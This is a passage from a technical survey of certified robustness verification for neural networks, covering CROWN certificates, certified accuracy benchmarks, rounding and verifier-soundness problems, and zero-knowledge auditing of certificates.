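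Newer methods relax IBP training by combining it with attacks. SABR runs an attack to find a point in the ball with high loss, then applies IBP only to a smaller box around that point. MTL-IBP computes the IBP loss for the whole ball and takes a weighted average with the loss on an attacked input. Neither training loss is guaranteed to be at least as large as the worst-case loss, but the certificate is still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

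### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, four of them on CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN checked each network on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All perturbations are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. "Timed out" means that the verifier did not reach an answer.

| $\varepsilon$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
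|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Training a network for certification greatly reduces its accuracy. Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the standard CNN-7 architecture trained for certification misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. Only about a third of all test images receive a certificate.

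At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the verifier's time limit affects the comparison between the two networks. If every image that timed out were robust, the certified accuracy would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. The verifier spent more than 800 hours on the 2,994 images that timed out across all six networks.

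Progress has been slow at the larger radius, $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The IBP-trained classifier in the 2021 comparison described earlier had a certified accuracy of 29.90% at this radius, with IBP alone as the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automatic search and found only modest differences between them at this radius. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high ordinary accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP had the highest overall.

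The newer methods have a clearer advantage at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. SABR generally gave the highest ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. Better tuning also raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points over its best earlier results, so some of the apparent progress since 2020 came from comparisons with poorly tuned older methods.

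Published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on held-out training images instead, every method gave strictly worse combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy on the test set. They also found that cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change how the methods compared on CIFAR-10. For the MTL-IBP networks at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

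## What a certificate guarantees and what it does not

A CROWN certificate applies to one network, one example, one norm and one perturbation size. Let $F(x)$ be the class with the highest score at input $x$. If the margin bound at $\varepsilon$ is positive for every rival class, then

$$F(x) = F(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The guarantee holds regardless of what an attacker knows or can compute. No input in the certified ball changes the prediction, so even someone who knows the weights, the verifier and the certificate, and has unlimited computing power, can't find one.

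Changing any of the four items calls for a new certificate. Fine-tuning or compressing a network produces a different network, which the old proof doesn't cover. Changing the norm can shrink the radius. For an image with $n$ pixel values, the largest $\ell_\infty$ ball inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ has radius $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. An $\ell_2$ certificate of 1.0 on a 784-pixel MNIST image therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only about 0.036. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate also holds in $\ell_2$ at the same radius, because the $\ell_\infty$ ball contains the $\ell_2$ ball.

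### Certificates and failed attacks

Surviving every known attack does not guarantee that a network is robust, since a better attack might succeed. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained networks to have adversarial examples that attacks miss. They picked inputs near their examples and trained each network to misclassify those inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. The 26 finished networks have 206 hidden adversarial examples, all within the permitted distance, and the researchers' screening attacks found none of them.

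One part of the training loss pushed the network to give each chosen input a wrong class by only a small margin, because a large margin made the input easier for attacks to find. The other part was adversarial training on perturbations from several recent rounds. Training on only the newest perturbations had trouble converging, because correcting the network on one perturbation often caused errors on earlier ones. Someone who tested the finished networks only with standard attacks would probably conclude that they were robust around these examples.

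### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also gives a certified radius, but the radius applies to a smoothed classifier $G$ built from an ordinary classifier $F$, not to $F$ itself. For an image $x$, $G$ returns the class that $F$ is most likely to output when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel.

Suppose that $F$ gives class $c$ to a noisy copy of $x_0$ with probability $p > 1/2$. Moving the image by an $\ell_2$ distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The probability of class $c$ falls fastest if a flat boundary separates $c$ from the other classes at right angles to the movement, and in that case it falls to

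$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above 1/2 as long as $d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius of $G$.

For a large network, nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. If $F$ gives class $c$ to all of 100,000 noisy copies, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of using an overestimate of $p$, so the expected number of such errors among 10,000 certificates is up to ten.

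CROWN's certificate has no such probability, and it covers the original network $F$. A smoothing certificate covers $G$, so the user has to deploy $G$, which means running $F$ on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. However, smoothing needs only the outputs of $F$ and no bounds on its neurons, so it works on networks that are too large or complicated for CROWN.

### Wrong labels and unseen inputs

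A certificate guarantees that $F(x) = F(x_0)$ for every $x$ within the certified radius, but $F(x_0)$ may be the wrong class. A classifier that labels every image a seven has an unlimited certified radius at every image, including images of other digits. Certified accuracy therefore counts an example only if the network also classifies it correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of each of the ten digits, this classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10% at every $\varepsilon$.

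A certificate for a test image covers only the images inside its perturbation ball, and certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample. The linear digit classifier in *TORCHLEAN* has certificates for 318 of 360 test images, or 88.3%. If the test images are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share among all such images runs from about 85% to 91%. The interval would be much narrower with 10,000 test images, but it would still apply only to images drawn from the same source. A new camera or a new group of writers could change the accuracy and the share of images that CROWN can certify.

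A user can also run the verifier on each new input. Suppose an attacker has altered an unseen original image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the verifier certifies the altered image at radius $\varepsilon$. The original is within $\varepsilon$ of the altered image, so the network gives both the same class. That class may still be wrong, because the network could have misclassified the original. If the verifier fails to certify an input, the input may still be robust, because CROWN is incomplete.

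### Changes that leave the ball

Many harmless or easily made changes are large in the usual norms. Raising the brightness of every pixel by 0.15 takes an MNIST image outside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1. Shifting or rotating a digit slightly can turn black pixels at the edge of a stroke white, changing them by up to 1. A white 5-by-5-pixel sticker on a black background also has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1. Its $\ell_2$ size is 5, compared with a radius of 1.0 in the MNIST test of SDP-CROWN. A certificate for a ball that excludes these changed images does not guarantee how the network will classify them.

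Text has a similar problem because a language model represents words as lists of numbers, and replacing one word can move the input a long way. The synonym certificates described earlier address this by covering a list of permitted replacements, but not synonyms missing from the list or sentences rewritten from scratch.

A verifier can sometimes cover such changes if someone can describe them mathematically. For rotations, one could add a first stage to the network that takes an angle and computes the pixels of the rotated image. The verifier would then bound the class scores for every angle between, say, $-5$ and 5 degrees. Because the angle is the only input, the verifier could also split the range into small pieces. The certificate would cover only rotations in that range, and a rotated image with a sticker on it would need another certificate.

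### When the right answer changes inside the ball

A constant prediction is a mistake if the correct answer changes within the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made MNIST images where this happens. Their automated method tried small rotations and shifts of images of other digits, picked the closest match to a test image, and used it to alter the test image by the full permitted $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

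Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. For 98 of 100 unaltered images, everyone gave the same label.

| $\varepsilon$ | Automated alterations that succeeded | Hand-made alterations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested these images on a network that other researchers had trained for certification, which had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On the 100 automatically generated images at that perturbation size, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. A network that almost never changes its prediction would agree with people about this often, since people changed their reading of roughly 37% of the images. On the 50 hand-made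 images, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time.

A radius of 0.4 is very large for pixel values between 0 and 1. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. No network can have certificates of that radius for both a three and an eight, because it would have to give the grey image both labels.

At a perturbation radius of 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. A network can still recover the original digit by checking which pixels are above 0.5. But a person sees a grey stroke at 0.4 on a black background as part of the digit, so adding one can turn a three into an eight. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can learn this kind of threshold rule because MNIST digits are nearly black and white. They point out that the number of pixels above 0.5 helps predict whether an MNIST digit is an eight,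 and that perturbations of 0.4 barely change that number.

Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct but blame the choice of ball, whose bounds they call "mis-specified". If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently, a correct prediction should stay constant throughout the ball. They cite evidence that perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10. The usual benchmark sizes, 2/255 and 8/255, are well below that.

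A smaller ball does not fully remove the difficulty, because the standard norms do not measure changes in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with two alterations of the same $\ell_2$ size. One adds noise that people can't see and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple, so any $\ell_2$ ball centered on the original photograph that contains the noisy image also contains the pineapple image.

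Finding a better distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier if the distance must always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. With such a distance, one could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

They also found that training for robustness made the problem worse. Networks that resisted even small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, below 0.1, were more likely than an undefended network to miss a change in the digit. On successful alterations at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. These percentages are uncertain because they come from a small number of MNIST images, but every robust network they tested did worse than the undefended one. Adding rotated and shifted images to the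 training data helped, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

### The mathematical network and the running one

CROWN's proof treats weights and scores as exact real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. A computer working from left to right therefore gets

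$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad 2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1 = 1.$$

The order in which a computer adds the terms of a sum can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and it can vary from run to run. Because rounding depends on this order, the running network may give different scores for the same input.

In an ordinary network these differences are small. For a sum of $n$ terms in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard worst-case estimate of the rounding error is $(n-1) \times 2^{-24}$ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 1,024 terms whose absolute values sum to 100, the estimate is about 0.006, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

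However, even a small rounding error matters near the certified radius, because the search for that radius ends where the margin bound reaches zero. One precaution is to require a margin bound larger than the combined rounding error of the verifier and the running network. In the worked example, the margin bound is $1.25 - 3\varepsilon$, and requiring it to be at least 0.01 reduces the certified radius only from 0.4167 to 0.4133. It is harder to prove that 0.01 exceeds the combined rounding error for a given network.

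### Networks built to exploit rounding

An attacker who supplies the network can make rounding matter much more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They altered an MNIST classifier so that its predictions depended on the precision or order of its calculations. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

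They then ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, on such networks. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in the network that depended on precision. Among the three networks that depended on the order of operations, all eight caught it in the easiest and missed it in the hardest. Several also caught it in the middle one, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since they prove that the verifiers' methods do not guarantee detection.

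The precision result is the most worrying in practice, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common. The hardest order-dependent network behaved normally in all eight computing environments tested. It fails only under an unusual order of operations, which the verifiers' proofs don't exclude. These experiments aren't evidence that ordinary training produces such networks. The results matter most to a buyer who gets both the network and its certificate from someone else.

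Rounding also makes it hard to say whether a counterexample is real. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the input or output conditions by up to a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026, which requires a counterexample to meet the input conditions exactly. The organisers then compute its output with fixed versions of the software. If that output breaks the property, the counterexample counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If it breaks the property only when a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is allowed, the tool that found it still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof receive no penalty.

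The organisers acknowledge that this is a compromise. Their reference calculation also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

### Errors in the verifier

A sound algorithm can also have a faulty implementation. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, but these claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of the problems, so comparing the tools' results could not expose the error.

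Zhou and colleagues address this weakness by planting hidden adversarial examples in networks. Each planted example violates the property being checked, so any verifier that reports a proof has made a mistake. They mix these problems with ordinary ones so that developers can't assume every property is false. The networks include convolutional networks and transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations.

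The tests revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. One of the researchers, Huan Zhang, is a leader of the α,β-CROWN team, so they were partly testing their own tool. That team later proposed a version of the benchmark for VNN-COMP 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every problem in that version has a counterexample, so a verifier that claims a proof probably has a bug.

A verifier that passes these tests may still have other bugs. The planted examples can reveal an error only if it affects one of these networks, so operations that these networks don't use remain untested.

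### Outward rounding

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal places, for example, it would enclose 2/3 between 0.666 and 0.667. Each interval then contains the exact result, even when the verifier computes it from earlier intervals.

Rounding the bounds outward also covers the running network if the verifier follows the same order of operations at the same precision. For $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, the first addition gives the interval $[2^{24},\, 2^{24}+2]$, because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has no number between the two ends. Subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves $[0, 2]$, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0. If the verifier subtracts first, it gets exactly $[1,1]$, which is correct for the mathematical network, but the running network may output 0.

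Szász and colleagues prove that the same distinction holds for interval methods, and they argue that it also applies to CROWN's implementations. Bounds that follow the order of operations in a fixed, fully known environment are sound for the network that runs there. If the order can vary, the verifier's bounds have to cover the smallest and largest results that any possible order can produce. They suspect that finding these two results is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always work. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as another possible solution.

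### Checkable proofs in TorchLean

A user can avoid having to trust a large verifier by checking its certificate with a smaller program. TorchLean, a framework that George and colleagues built in the proof language Lean, works this way. An outside verifier supplies pre-activation bounds, linear bounds and, if it used them, the slopes from α-CROWN and the neuron states from β-CROWN. The checker tests whether these fit the network and satisfy the required inequalities, so a bad certificate should fail.

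TorchLean is also designed to prevent a mismatch between the analysed network and the one that runs. People normally train a network in one program and export it to another format for verification. The export may change how the network pads an image or which axis it applies a bias to, so a verifier can produce a valid certificate for a different network from the one that runs. TorchLean instead uses a single mathematical definition of the network for running it, computing its gradients and bounding its outputs.

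Different parts of the framework have different levels of assurance:

| Part | Basis for relying on it |
|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation for supported operations | Proof in Lean |
| Gradient calculation for supported networks | Proof in Lean, given correct rules for each operation |
| Lean's own model of basic 32-bit arithmetic | Proof that it matches a mathematical model of rounding, apart from overflow and other special values |
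| Certificates from outside verifiers | A check in Lean |
| Graphics card code and ordinary fast floating-point arithmetic | Trust or testing |
| Bounds on functions such as exponentials from an outside numerical library | Trust in that library |

The last two rows matter for the 30 MNIST problems described earlier, of which CROWN proved six. A Python program converted the networks and properties into a format that Lean could read, and Lean recomputed the bounds using the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, can't check that arithmetic, so the six CROWN proofs depend on both the conversion and the arithmetic being correct.

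Using Lean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic removes the need for some of this trust but is very slow. In an experiment on neural network controllers, one stage of training took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the exact model, roughly 80,000 times as long. Checking a certificate can be much faster, averaging 0.032 milliseconds per image for the linear digit classifier. George and colleagues have not yet rebuilt all of α,β-CROWN in Lean, and their framework supports only some of what modern networks use.

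### Certificates without access to the weights

Computing or checking a CROWN certificate normally requires the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that lets an outside auditor check a CROWN certificate without seeing the weights. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

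The auditor and the owner first agree on the example, $\varepsilon$, the network's architecture and the property to prove. The process then has four steps:

1. The owner runs CROWN with whole numbers in place of real ones, because the cryptography can't handle floating-point arithmetic.
2. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights and to every intermediate result. The commitment hides these values but prevents the owner from changing them later.
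3. The owner produces cryptographic proofs that each matrix product, choice of line and rounding step follows the rules, and that the final bounds establish the property.
4. The auditor checks the proofs against the commitment.

The main technical problem is proving that a line stays above or below an activation function over a whole interval whose ends are secret. For an upper line $h_U$ and an S-shaped function $\sigma$, the smallest value of $h_U - \sigma$ occurs either at an end of the interval or where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at at most two points, so four comparisons are enough.

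One of those two points may lie outside the interval, where the line is allowed to cross the curve. Telling the auditor whether it does would leak information about the hidden bounds. PANDA avoids this with a single condition on the right-hand point, $z_2$:

$$(u - z_2)\,\big(h_U(z_2) - \sigma(z_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

The condition requires the line to be on or above the curve at $z_2$ if $z_2 < u$, and on or below it if $z_2 > u$. CROWN's lines always satisfy the second requirement. The auditor learns that the condition holds but not which case applies.

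The researchers tested PANDA on MNIST networks from the original CROWN experiments, using one processor core and up to 72 GiB of memory. The times are averages per certificate:

| Network | CROWN alone | Producing the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×20, ReLU | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3×1024, ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4×1024, ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
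| 4×1024, sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| 4×1024, tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The largest networks have about 2.9 million parameters. For the ReLU version, producing a proof takes roughly 500 times as long as running CROWN. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only networks with about 100 parameters, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It failed to produce a proof even for the 2×20 network within one hour and 512 GiB of memory.

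PANDA's proofs concern the whole-number version of CROWN's calculation. The paper does not prove that this version is sound for either a whole-number network or the original floating-point one. In the experiments, PANDA certified every property that CROWN had, and on MNIST its bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3% on average. A small difference could still turn a margin bound just below zero into a positive one. *Certified but Private* points to another 2026 system, Azkaban, which keeps its guarantee by tracking rounding errors with intervals, but its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger.

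The code that the researchers timed also leaves out the steps that hide the weights, so they warn against using it to protect a confidential network. They estimate that adding those steps would increase the proving time by a small constant factor. Even the full protocol would reveal the number and size of the layers, unless the owner added dummy layers to disguise them.

The certificate proves a property of the committed weights, but the owner could answer customers' queries with a different network. To rule this out for a particular prediction, the owner could use another zero-knowledge system to prove that the prediction came from the committed weights. The owner could also show the auditor only the examples that CROWN certified. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the examples and $\varepsilon$ and counting every missing proof as a failure.
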